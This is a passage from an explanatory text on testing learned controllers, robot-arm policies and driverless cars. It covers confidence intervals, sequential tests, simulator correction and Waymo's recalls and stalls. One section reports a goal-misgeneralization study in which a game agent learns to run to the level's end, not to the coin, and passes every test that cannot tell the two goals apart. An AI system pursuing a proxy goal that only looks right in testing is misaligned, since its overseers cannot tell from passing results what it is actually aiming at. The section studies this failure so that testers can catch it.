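A search that finds no failures can prove a controller safe only if the scores vary smoothly between the conditions it tried. Ghosh and colleagues assume they do. Under that assumption, if the lower estimate of the score is above zero everywhere, the controller is safe with high probability. Many controllers break the assumption, including the steel-rolling program that took the wrong branch because of a 15-nanometer difference. A search can also miss a failure because nobody included the condition that causes it. For example, if the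 simulator gives the cart a perfect motor, no choice of starting position will reveal that the real motor is faulty.

A balloon may drift out of range because no controller could have stayed in range in those winds. A search for winds that drive Perciatelli44 out of range would mostly find winds like these. Searching for winds in which the planner stays in range and Perciatelli44 drifts away would be more useful, because the planner's success shows that staying in range was possible.

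### A coin at the end of the level

A controller trained in a perfect simulator can still learn the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this with a video game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent to run and jump through levels full of obstacles, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the far end. When they placed the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran skillfully to the end of the level and ignored the coin.

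The coin game was used for both training and testing, so there was no simulation gap. The reward was also correct. The failure therefore differs from one in *Machine Learning Methods for Planning and Control of Stratospheric Balloons*, a thesis in which a balloon earned more reward for flying around the target than through it. An engineer could find that fault by examining the reward. In the coin game, the reward was for the coin, but "go to the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward in every level the agent had seen.

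If the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that only runs to the end can behave identically in every test, and both can score 100%. No number of tests on such levels can distinguish the two goals. They show that the agent reaches the coin when it is at the end, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the agent reaches the coin wherever it is.

The obvious remedy is to move the coin during training. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent missed the coin less often when they moved it in even a small share of the training levels. But when few levels have a moved coin, a high success rate can hide the failure. If the coin is moved in 2% of levels and an agent that runs to the end misses it in all of them, the agent still succeeds in 98% of levels, which is above the 96% that Amir and colleagues required of their robot policies. A test of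 100 random levels also has a 13% chance of containing no moved coin.

Testers should therefore choose levels where the two goals conflict and report those results separately. Falsification can help if it is allowed to vary the coin's position, but someone must first suspect that the position matters. An agent that passes with coins in every position might still be heading for anything round and yellow, and testers would need a level with a decoy to find out.

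Loon's balloons were meant to connect phones, but their score measured time in range of the station. A balloon that hovered above the station with too little power to run its transmitter would get a perfect score without connecting anyone. Loon's engineers could tell whether this was happening in the Pacific trial because they recorded power use as well as position.

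## Measuring the success rate of learned robot arms

Loon could express its goal as a distance from the station, but a robot arm in a kitchen may receive its goal as a sentence, such as "put the cup in the sink". Nobody can list every state of every kitchen in which that sentence is true, so developers run the robot many times and count its successes.

General-purpose policies for such arms are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They usually learn without a reward, by imitating the movements of robots that people steer through many tasks by remote control. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute trained such policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. Their network uses up to six camera images to plan the next 16 movements of two arms.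 The robot carries out the first eight, which takes 0.8 seconds, and then the network plans again.

### Why the proofs do not carry over

A proof that a closed loop reaches its goal needs a model f of the plant and a set G of goal states. For the docking spacecraft, f was a linear equation and G was a square.

For the cup, f would have to predict how the cup slips between the fingers, how it lands and what the cameras record next. An engineer could model one cup in one kitchen, but the instruction applies to any cup and any sink. The network is also far larger than those solvers can handle. Its six color input images of 224 by 224 pixels contain about 900,000 numbers, while each ACAS Xu network has five inputs.

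The set G is just as hard to write down. Manganaris and colleagues explain that formal methods start from a function that lists which basic statements are true in each state. For the cart, this function only has to compare x with 0.05. For the cup, it would have to recognize from images when a cup is in a sink and decide whether a cup balanced on the rim counts as in the sink. A developer could train a second network to do this, but would then have to verify that network too.

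### What a count of successes shows

Suppose a robot puts the cup in the sink in 18 of 20 trials. Its true success rate, the share of trials in which it would succeed if they continued forever, may not be 90%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible rates. The lower end, about 68%, is the rate at which 18 or more successes in 20 trials would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end, about 99%, is the rate at which 18 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. If the experiment were repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

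| Successes | Trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 45 | 50 | 78% to 97% |
| 90 | 100 | 82% to 95% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval for a success rate takes roughly four times as many trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, note that most studies use few trials, typically 20 to 40, because someone has to reset the scene after each one.

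A robot that succeeds in every trial can still fail later. If it completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, its developer can use the calculation that Akella and colleagues applied to whole runs to be 95% confident that it fails at most 0.3% of the time. Showing a failure rate of at most 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Long tasks need very reliable stages. In one of Toyota's tasks, the robot cores an apple, fetches and unsheathes a knife, halves and slices the apple, wipes the knife, and puts it away. If a task has ten stages and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently, the whole task succeeds 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 60%. The stages may not be independent, so the actual rate could be anywhere from 50%, if each failure spoils a different run, to 95%, if the same difficult runs cause every failure. A tester can measure the rate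 without knowing how the failures are related by counting complete runs. If 59 in a row succeed, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is at least 95%.

### Where the trials come from

These calculations assume that each trial is an independent draw from the conditions the robot will work in. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) state this assumption in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, but in one of their experiments a robot folded a towel from five chosen starting arrangements, ten times each.

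Suppose a robot is tested ten times from each of five starting arrangements, and it always succeeds from four of them and always fails from the fifth. It succeeds in 40 of 50 trials, and the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 90% for its success rate. But the tester has sampled only five arrangements. Even if these were drawn at random, four successes in five give an interval of 28% to more than 99%. Repeating trials from the same arrangement shows how consistent the robot is there, but little about how it performs from others.

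### Toyota's blind trials

The TRI LBM Team tested whether training on many tasks helps a robot with a particular one. They trained their general policy further on a single task and compared it with a policy trained only on that task.

The evaluation consisted of 1,800 trials on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition, and more than 47,000 in simulation. For each starting arrangement, an operator ran all the policies in random order without knowing which was which. Between runs, the operator restored the scene by matching the live camera picture to a stored one. These precautions kept changes in lighting, or an operator's preference for one policy, from biasing the comparison.

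Averaged over tasks, the policies with general training did better than those without it, and they needed a third to a fifth as much task-specific data to perform equally well. In familiar simulated conditions, they were clearly better on 3 of 16 tasks. When the lighting, camera positions, colors and textures changed, they were clearly better on 10.

The success rates are a poor guide to how the robots would do in a home, because the team deliberately made the tasks hard. They aimed for a success rate of about 50%, since policies that nearly always succeed or fail are difficult to tell apart. With 25 successes in 50 trials, the interval for the true success rate is about 36% to 64%, so even this large study could miss moderate differences on a single task. The team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

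In simulation, the further-trained policy turned a cup upside down in only 33.5% of 200 runs. In 89 of the 200, the robot stayed in its initial pose until time ran out. The demonstrations may be part of the cause, since some began with a period in which the operator hardly moved the robot, and the team found that policies trained on these periods had trouble getting started. The team had cut these periods from the data for this last stage of training, but not from the data for the general training before it.

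The time limit also affects the measured success rate. Robots turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation, where a program ended each run after a fixed time. When the team applied the same limit to the real runs, the real success rate fell to a similar level. Reports therefore need to state the time limit along with the success rate.

### Who decides what counts

In a simulator, a program can judge success because it can read every object's position. For example, it can count an apple as in the bin when their centers are close enough together. With a real robot, a person usually judges success.

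Toyota's operators answered yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people then checked about 27% of the nearly 2,700 runs. They disagreed with the operators about success in 2.31% of the runs they checked, and about 6.25% of the individual questions. Disagreement at this rate hardly matters when comparing success rates of 40% and 70%, but it would affect about 23 of 1,000 runs, so such judgments could not support a claim of 99.9% success.

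The questions also produced a partial score for each run, the share of the task's steps that the robot completed. Partial scores can distinguish between policies that rarely finish. In apple slicing, the further-trained policy completed at least part of the task in every run, while the single-task policy sometimes completed none of it. But different behaviors can produce the same average. On the scale that Badithela and colleagues use, a successful grasp scores 0.5 and a completed task scores 1. A robot that always grasps the cup and never lets go of it averages 0.5, and so does one that finishes half its runs and fails to grasp anything in the others. Only the second robot ever puts a cup in the sink, so a developer who wants to show that a robot reaches its goal has to report completed runs separately.

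### Stopping a comparison early

Testers would like to stop as soon as it is clear which policy is better, and to continue when it is not. But an ordinary statistical test limits the chance of a false verdict to, say, 5% only if the number of trials is fixed in advance. A tester who finds no clear difference after 50 trials, runs 50 more and tests again has two chances to reach a false verdict, so the risk rises above 5%. When Snyder and colleagues applied a standard test after every trial in simulated data, the rate of false verdicts exceeded the test's limit.

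Their own method, STEP, allows a check after every round, in which each policy gets one trial:

1. The tester chooses an error limit, such as 5%, and a maximum number of rounds.
2. A program treats the error limit as a budget and releases an equal part of it each round. With a maximum of 50 rounds, each adds 0.1 percentage points.
3. For every round, the program works out which pairs of success counts justify stopping. It includes as many as it can while keeping the chance of a false verdict, for policies that are equally good, within the budget released so far.
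4. The tester runs the trials and stops when the counts reach one of these pairs. If that never happens, the comparison ends undecided.

The program does its calculations before the first trial, so the tester only has to look up each result.

| Comparison | Success rates over all trials | Maximum rounds | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, less and more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
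| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | Undecided |
| Stacking cubes in simulation, two policies | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

Large differences between policies show up in few trials, but for the carrot, 100 trials of each policy were not enough to tell them apart. By a standard formula, a fixed-size test would need about 490 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference.

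In the cube result, the comparison test correctly identifies the better policy, but that policy still fails 97% of the time. To establish that a policy is good enough, a developer needs a lower bound on its success rate.

STEP handles only trials scored as success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential tests to finer scores, and reports that the tests still save many trials when the difference between policies is large.

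### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Simulated trials are cheap, but their success rate may be wrong. Badithela and colleagues correct it by running some trials in both places. Their method, SureSim, has four steps:

1. Choose a random set of situations, such as different objects to pick up, and simulate the policy in all of them.
2. Pick some of these situations at random and run the real robot there too.
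3. For each pair, subtract the simulated score from the real one, and average the differences.
4. Add this average to the average simulated score over all situations.

Suppose the average success rate in simulation is 0.70 over 760 objects. For 60 of them, the average is 0.68 in simulation and 0.55 on the real robot. Adding the difference of −0.13 to 0.70 gives a corrected estimate of 0.57. This is slightly higher than the 0.55 from the real trials alone because the 60 objects were a little harder in simulation than the full set.

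This would expose the cart with the faulty motor at once, even if the developer did not know what was wrong with the simulator. If the simulator models a perfect motor, every simulated run scores 1, every real run that starts outside the goal scores 0, and the corrected estimate is 0.

The correction comes from a limited number of pairs, so it has its own uncertainty, which more simulation cannot remove. The method helps only if the differences vary less than the real scores do. When real and simulated scores are equally spread out, this requires a correlation above 0.5. The simulator therefore has to predict which situations are hard, as well as how often the robot succeeds overall.

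Badithela and colleagues tested this on an arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and now had to move other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The correlation was 0.72. With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulations, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for real trials alone. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials than it would have taken to get the narrower interval without simulation. For a general-purpose policy with a correlation of 0.59, it needed over 20% fewer. In another test of that policy, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulations did not help.

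Those savings are modest given the work of building 3D models of the objects and matching the cameras and lighting. In the tomato experiment, each real score was an average over five starting positions, so 60 pairs required 300 robot runs. The guarantee also assumes that all the objects come from the same population, but the extra simulated ones came from a separate online collection, which the researchers filtered to resemble the real ones.

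### Testing in seven universities

A single laboratory can test robots in only a limited number of kitchens. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) distributes testing across seven universities that own the same type of robot arm. An evaluator sets up any scene, writes any instruction, and runs two policies one after the other without knowing which policies they are. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why.

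A program turns these preferences into a ranking. The usual approach gives each policy a number for its ability and sets the chance that A beats B at

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the two abilities. It then finds the numbers that best fit the results. Atreya and colleagues added terms for how hard a task is and how well each policy suits it, because an easy task reveals little about which policy is better.

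Evaluators made 612 paired comparisons of seven policies. To provide a reference ranking, they also ran all seven policies on every task, 4,284 runs in total, and the policies were ranked by average progress. The ranking from paired comparisons agreed with this reference better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. The paired comparisons had an advantage because the reference came from the same scenes. Still, a policy meant for any kitchen should be tested in varied scenes, and the fixed test had few.

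A ranking does not measure how often any of the policies succeeds. The formula uses only the difference between abilities, so seven excellent policies and seven poor ones could produce the same numbers. The evaluators also choose tasks that seem suitable for the robots, which may differ from what a household would ask. Their preferences can also depend on things other than reaching the goal. Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but preferred one, for example because it moved faster.

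### What "99.9% confidence" covers

In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger-sounding claim. They trained neural networks to steer a simulated car along a planned path, past three obstacles and into a target area within a fixed number of steps. For each of three planned starting points, they ran 1,000 simulations from a small region around it. Every run succeeded, and they conclude that a future run will do the same with 99.9% confidence.

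The method, conformal prediction, scores each run by how far it strayed from a series of safe boxes or missed the target. A perfect run scores zero, and all 1,000 runs did. If a new run is drawn in the same way, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,001. The chance that it scores above zero, which would make it the sole worst run, is therefore at most 1 in 1,001, or just under 0.1%.

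The 99.9% applies to the whole procedure of making 1,000 test runs, taking the worst score as the limit, and making one more run. It is the chance that the last run stays within the limit. It does not mean that the developer can be 99.9% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A controller with a failure rate of 0.1% would still have a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.3%, or 99.9% confident that it is at most 0.7%.

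The number also applies only to new runs of the same three-variable car model, with starting states and disturbances drawn from the same distribution, though the developer does not need to know that distribution. Xu and colleagues state that the network itself has no formal tracking guarantee. Within these limits, the result is useful because the score measures whether the car reaches its goal as well as whether it stays safe, so a car that stayed parked would fail.

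Each simulated run took about 0.025 seconds, so 1,000 took less than half a minute. Toyota's 1,800 real trials took far more work and were spread over many tasks and policies. A robot arm will therefore rarely be tested enough to support a figure like 99.9%, even if its tests are more realistic than the car's.

### When conditions change after the test

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation among trials run under the same conditions, but not for a change in those conditions. The spill-cleaning robot succeeded in 80% of 50 trials with a white towel and a short blue mug, which gives an interval of 66% to 90%. With a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug, the same policy succeeded in 28% of trials. More trials with the white towel and blue mug would have narrowed the interval but not moved it closer to 28%.

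The TRI LBM Team say such shifts are almost unavoidable in real use. They tested the effect of new objects, added clutter and robot stations that had supplied no training data for the task, and success fell on most tasks. These tests broaden a claim, but only to the kinds of change they include.

A developer who can estimate how often the robot will face untested conditions can at least state a cautious lower bound on its success rate. If the robot succeeds in 95% of tested conditions and these make up 90% of its work, the tests support an overall rate of only 85.5% (0.9 × 95%), because the robot might fail in all of the other 10%.

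The policy can change too. Toyota's intervals apply to particular trained networks, and training again on the same data could produce better or worse ones. After the trials, the team discovered that some of the training data was scaled incorrectly. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so they trained a corrected version and tested it in simulation on a smaller set of tasks. It performed about the same as the original in familiar conditions and better in changed ones. A company that updates its robots every month would have to choose each time between repeating the real trials and relying on a smaller check.

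## General rules of conduct for driverless cars

A driverless taxi's task, like the robot arm's, can be stated in one sentence: take this passenger to this address. But the right way to do it depends on what everyone else on the road does. If ten road users near a junction can each go ahead, wait or turn, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations for that moment alone. There are also situations that nobody anticipates. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued a recall in November 2026 after one of its cars followed a police officer's directions, something briefly obstructed the officer, and the car had a collision.

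Lawmakers and engineers write rules that apply in any situation, such as to drive carefully or keep a safe distance. A human driver fills in the details, but when the driver is a program, its developer has to fill them in, and a regulator has to decide whether the result is good enough.

### The British and UN standards

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out a "self-driving test". A vehicle passes if it is designed or adapted to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The test applies to stated locations and circumstances, which amount to an operating domain.

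The Act leaves the meaning of "acceptably safe" to a statement of principles that the government must write. In writing it, the government must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles. It cannot authorise any vehicle until the statement takes effect. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) reports that the government was consulting on the principles in June 2026.

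Neither half of the test requires the vehicle to complete a journey. A car that pulled into a legal parking space after 100 m and stayed there could pass both halves. If it stopped where it caused an illegal obstruction, that might count as an infraction. The provision that comes closest to requiring progress covers cars with nobody in charge on board. Their licensed operators are to have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. A stalled car is presumably such a problem, but the provision sets no deadline for the response.

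The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes their basis as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. There are two parallel texts, a UN Regulation with the number 185 and a Global Technical Regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the second requires a manufacturer to:

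- run a safety management system
- test in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task
- monitor its vehicles after deployment and report on them

This list does not include reaching the destination. The summary is only a few lines long, though, so the detailed provisions could still cover obstructing traffic.

### A following distance in numbers

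Engineers have tried to turn some of these general rules into formulas. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017. One of its rules is that a car must not hit the car in front. RSS turns this into a minimum gap by assuming the worst. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car keeps accelerating until it has had time to respond, and then brakes only moderately. The gap must be at least

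vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

Here v is the rear car's speed, w the front car's speed, ρ the response time, a the rear car's maximum acceleration, b its guaranteed braking, and B the front car's maximum braking. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is the rear car's braking distance, and the last, which is subtracted, is the front car's. If the total is negative, RSS requires no gap. The ground robot's monitor used nearly the same formula to check whether the robot could still slow down before a waypoint.

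Both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the required gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m. The gap depends heavily on the rear car's braking rate, and falls to about 13 m if that car can also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s².

Other drivers see a 40 m gap in front of a driverless car as room to merge. If a car 5 m long merges and stays there, the driverless car has to drop back about 45 m relative to the traffic to restore the gap, which delays it by 2.3 s. If this happens every 30 s, its average speed falls from 20 to 18.5 m/s, and a 10 km trip takes about 41 s longer.

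Constant merging would slow the car further but couldn't bring it to a halt, because below about 11.3 m/s (41 km/h) the formula requires no gap behind a car moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Still, a car driving that slowly in a 72 km/h lane is a nuisance and possibly a danger, which the formula for its own following distance doesn't account for.

A driverless car can get stuck when it is the one merging. If it is travelling at 20 m/s and needs 40 m of clear road ahead, and the driver behind it needs the same, the gap between two cars in the other lane must be about 85 m, including 5 m for the car itself. If the cars in that lane are all 35 m apart, no such gap appears, and the car waits at the end of the slip road. If the developer assumes that everyone can brake at 8 m/s², a gap of 31 m is enough and the car can merge into any of them, but that assumption may be false on a wet road. Human drivers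 often edge over until somebody makes room, which is hard to express as a minimum distance.

### When two rules conflict

A general rulebook for driverless cars has to settle conflicts between aims. For example, if a van is parked in a narrow street with a solid line down the middle, the car can stay behind the van, which delays the passenger, or cross the line, which breaks a traffic rule.

Censi and colleagues proposed rulebooks in 2019 as a way to specify how driverless cars should behave. Each rule has a measure of how badly a planned path violates it, such as metres driven over the line or seconds of delay, and the designers rank the rules by priority. The program compares two paths on the most important rule first and moves to the next rule only if they are equal. Designers may also leave two rules unranked relative to each other, so the rulebook may not determine which path is better.

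Suppose avoiding collisions ranks first, not crossing the solid line second, and avoiding delay third. With no oncoming traffic, waiting behind the van and crossing the line to pass it are equal under the first rule. Waiting is better under the second, so the third is not used, and the car waits however long the van stays. If avoiding delay ranks above not crossing the line, the car crosses immediately, even when the van's driver is already back at the wheel.

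A designer could add a condition, for example that a van which hasn't moved for 30 s counts as an obstacle and drivers may cross the line to pass it. The car then no longer gets stuck behind the van, but the program contains a number that doesn't come from any traffic law. The designer could instead weight the rules, so that one metre over the line counts as much as some number of seconds of delay. A long enough delay can then outweigh any rule, including one that protects people, unless the designer ranks the rules about injury strictly and weights only the rest.

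### "Careful and competent" as a test

A developer needs to know beforehand what a careful and competent driver would do, in enough detail for a program to check, whereas a court can judge a human driver after the event on the facts of one case.

UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, includes a model of a careful driver for one manoeuvre, when another car cuts in. The model driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking, and brakes at no more than 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If the model driver would avoid the crash, the automated car must avoid it too.

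This works because a crash is easy to recognise and braking is easy to calculate. It is harder to say how long a careful driver would wait at a dark traffic light before crossing, or when a driver should give up on a blocked street and turn round. Observing real drivers doesn't settle these questions, because they are not always careful. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 in which a Waymo car and five other vehicles drove past a stopped school bus while children were boarding. A test that used average local driving as its standard would not have flagged the Waymo car's behaviour.

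### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. The employee advises the car but does not drive it, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains.

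Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They had few problems in the first hours. At about 5 pm, the number of requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers took longer, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 pm.

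The cars could usually handle the junctions themselves. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The weak point was the queue for confirmations. Suppose 20 employees each need 30 seconds per answer, so together they answer 40 requests a minute. If 50 arrive each minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach an employee. At 39 requests a minute, there would be hardly any queue. A test with a few cars, or in a small power cut, could easily miss this backlog.

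The Commission counts a "stoppage event" whenever a car stops for at least 120 s and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo recorded 1,593 of them in the area during those eleven hours. Since each lasted at least two minutes, the stops totaled at least 53 hours. The company cautions that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that the count does not measure the effect on traffic.

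More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. These cars satisfied a progress property, since they eventually moved, but they missed a deadline that mattered a great deal to some of the people behind them. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters on their way to two fires found their route blocked. Crews had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to confuse stops with cars, since only 829 cars were in the area.

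The city's Board of Supervisors questioned the company on 2 March 2026. The company's representatives apologised, but declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many remote employees there were per car. Without those numbers, outsiders can't work out how large a surge the system could handle.

Waymo made two main technical changes. An internal alert now goes off when the cars' requests for confirmation at dark signals suddenly increase, so staff can react sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution early on, when its fleet was smaller. The changes make the cars rely more on their own reading of a dark junction. This is reasonable after 7,000 crossings, though Waymo does not report how many of those involved help from a remote employee.

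These two changes apply only to power cuts, and later stalls had other causes. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck among crowds and closed roads in San Francisco after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, some for so long that their batteries ran out. In March, witnesses in Culver City saw cars stop repeatedly at the same right turn, but FOX 11 could not establish why (*Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City*).

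### Cars that should have stayed put

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for such buses but set off again too early.

Waymo reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that its cars sometimes moved on while waiting for a school bus. The software has a feature meant to keep cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles, and it sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus. The software thus ranked a rule about other vehicles' progress above a rule that protects children.

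The feature already existed, but it caused this behaviour only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. A reviewer who read the rules and their order before August might have seen no harm in them, because the conflict arose only when the new predictions indicated that the car was in the way. A check of a ranking therefore has to include the software that decides when each rule applies.

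The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault. It updated every car between 5 and 17 November 2025, so that moving out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped.

The violations continued, and the Straits Times reports that most of them came after the 2025 update. In the Austin incident of January 2026, the car stopped correctly and sent a remote employee the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked.

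A similar conflict occurred on freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars could drive at speed into construction zones because they wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports six such incidents in Phoenix and seven around San Francisco in April and May 2026. On 5 November, three more cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere it had offered them.

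Waymo's cars have made opposite mistakes in floods, driving into water and stopping in the road. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a 40 mph road detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The resulting recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating domain to exclude faster roads when flooding was likely. In November, heavy rain fell on San Francisco and cars stopped in flooded streets, where other drivers had to steer around them. Waymo paused its service there, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). "Don't drive into water you can't cross" is a good rule, but how well a car can follow it depends on how well it can judge the water.

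### What the mileage figures measure

The best evidence for driverless cars is their crash record. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports Waymo's own comparison of its cars with human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made an independent comparison using older data.

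| | Waymo's comparison | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million | About 50 million |
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes with injuries | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injuries or deaths | 95% fewer | Not reported here |
| All crashes a human would probably report to police | Not reported here | 68% fewer |

The overall IIHS figure comes from 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The injury figures agree closely, which makes Waymo's own number more credible, although the independent study covers less than a fifth of the miles.

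Waymo adjusts the human figures for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* explains. Without this correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Clubic also notes that the IIHS found a crash rate in Austin 4% higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and includes almost no snow (Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*), so it does not cover the roads where cars entered construction zones. Critics add that the average human drives an older car, and that part of the gap may come from automatic emergency braking.

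None of these figures measures progress. A car that stands at a junction for 40 minutes has no crash and adds no miles, so the crash rate stays the same. The figures also leave out the delay to the ambulance behind it. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that safety dashboards can work as publicity that plays down traffic jams and minor incidents.

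Miles are also a poor measure of how well the cars serve their passengers. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 were driven without a passenger. A more direct measure would be the share of rides that reach the requested address within some margin of the promised time. A company could also publish how often its cars block a lane for more than two minutes, how often they request remote help and how long they wait for it. California already collects some of this data. But Waymo released the December count voluntarily and still claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports, so the public can't compare a stall rate with the crash rate.

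### How benchmarks score progress

Developers who compare driving programs in simulation usually score progress. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark in a driving simulator, originally multiplied the share of the route a car completed by a penalty factor for each violation. Running a red light multiplied the score by 0.7, and hitting a pedestrian multiplied it by 0.5.

A parked car scores zero under this system, so the most basic form of stalling earns nothing. But a car that stops halfway without breaking a rule scores 0.5, while one that runs a red light and finishes scores 0.7. A second red light lowers that score to 0.49, just below that of the car that stopped. Because the score multiplies route completion by the penalties for violations, a car can make up for breaking the law by driving farther, and few people would accept this particular trade-off on a real street. The score makes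 sense for ranking research programs, the benchmark's purpose, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of readiness.

nuPlan, a benchmark built from recordings of human driving, compares the car's progress with that of the human who drove the same stretch. A car that covers less than a fifth of the human's distance scores zero, however safe it was. This allows for traffic jams, because the human was stuck in them too. It has the same advantage as comparing two balloon controllers in the same wind, since the human's success shows that progress was possible. However, recordings of ordinary driving contain few blackouts or floods. Both benchmarks also score the car's own trip, so the time that a stalled car costs the people behind it does not count.

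### Stopping as the default

Most driverless cars have some version of the rule "if in doubt, stop". The rule makes sense because a stationary car does little harm in any collision it causes, and a wrong decision to wait is usually easier to undo than a wrong decision to go. It is also easier to prove that a car can brake than that it can find its way out of a confusing junction. The NTSB notes that, under the industry's standard definition of this level of automation, the car should bring itself to a safe stop when something fails.

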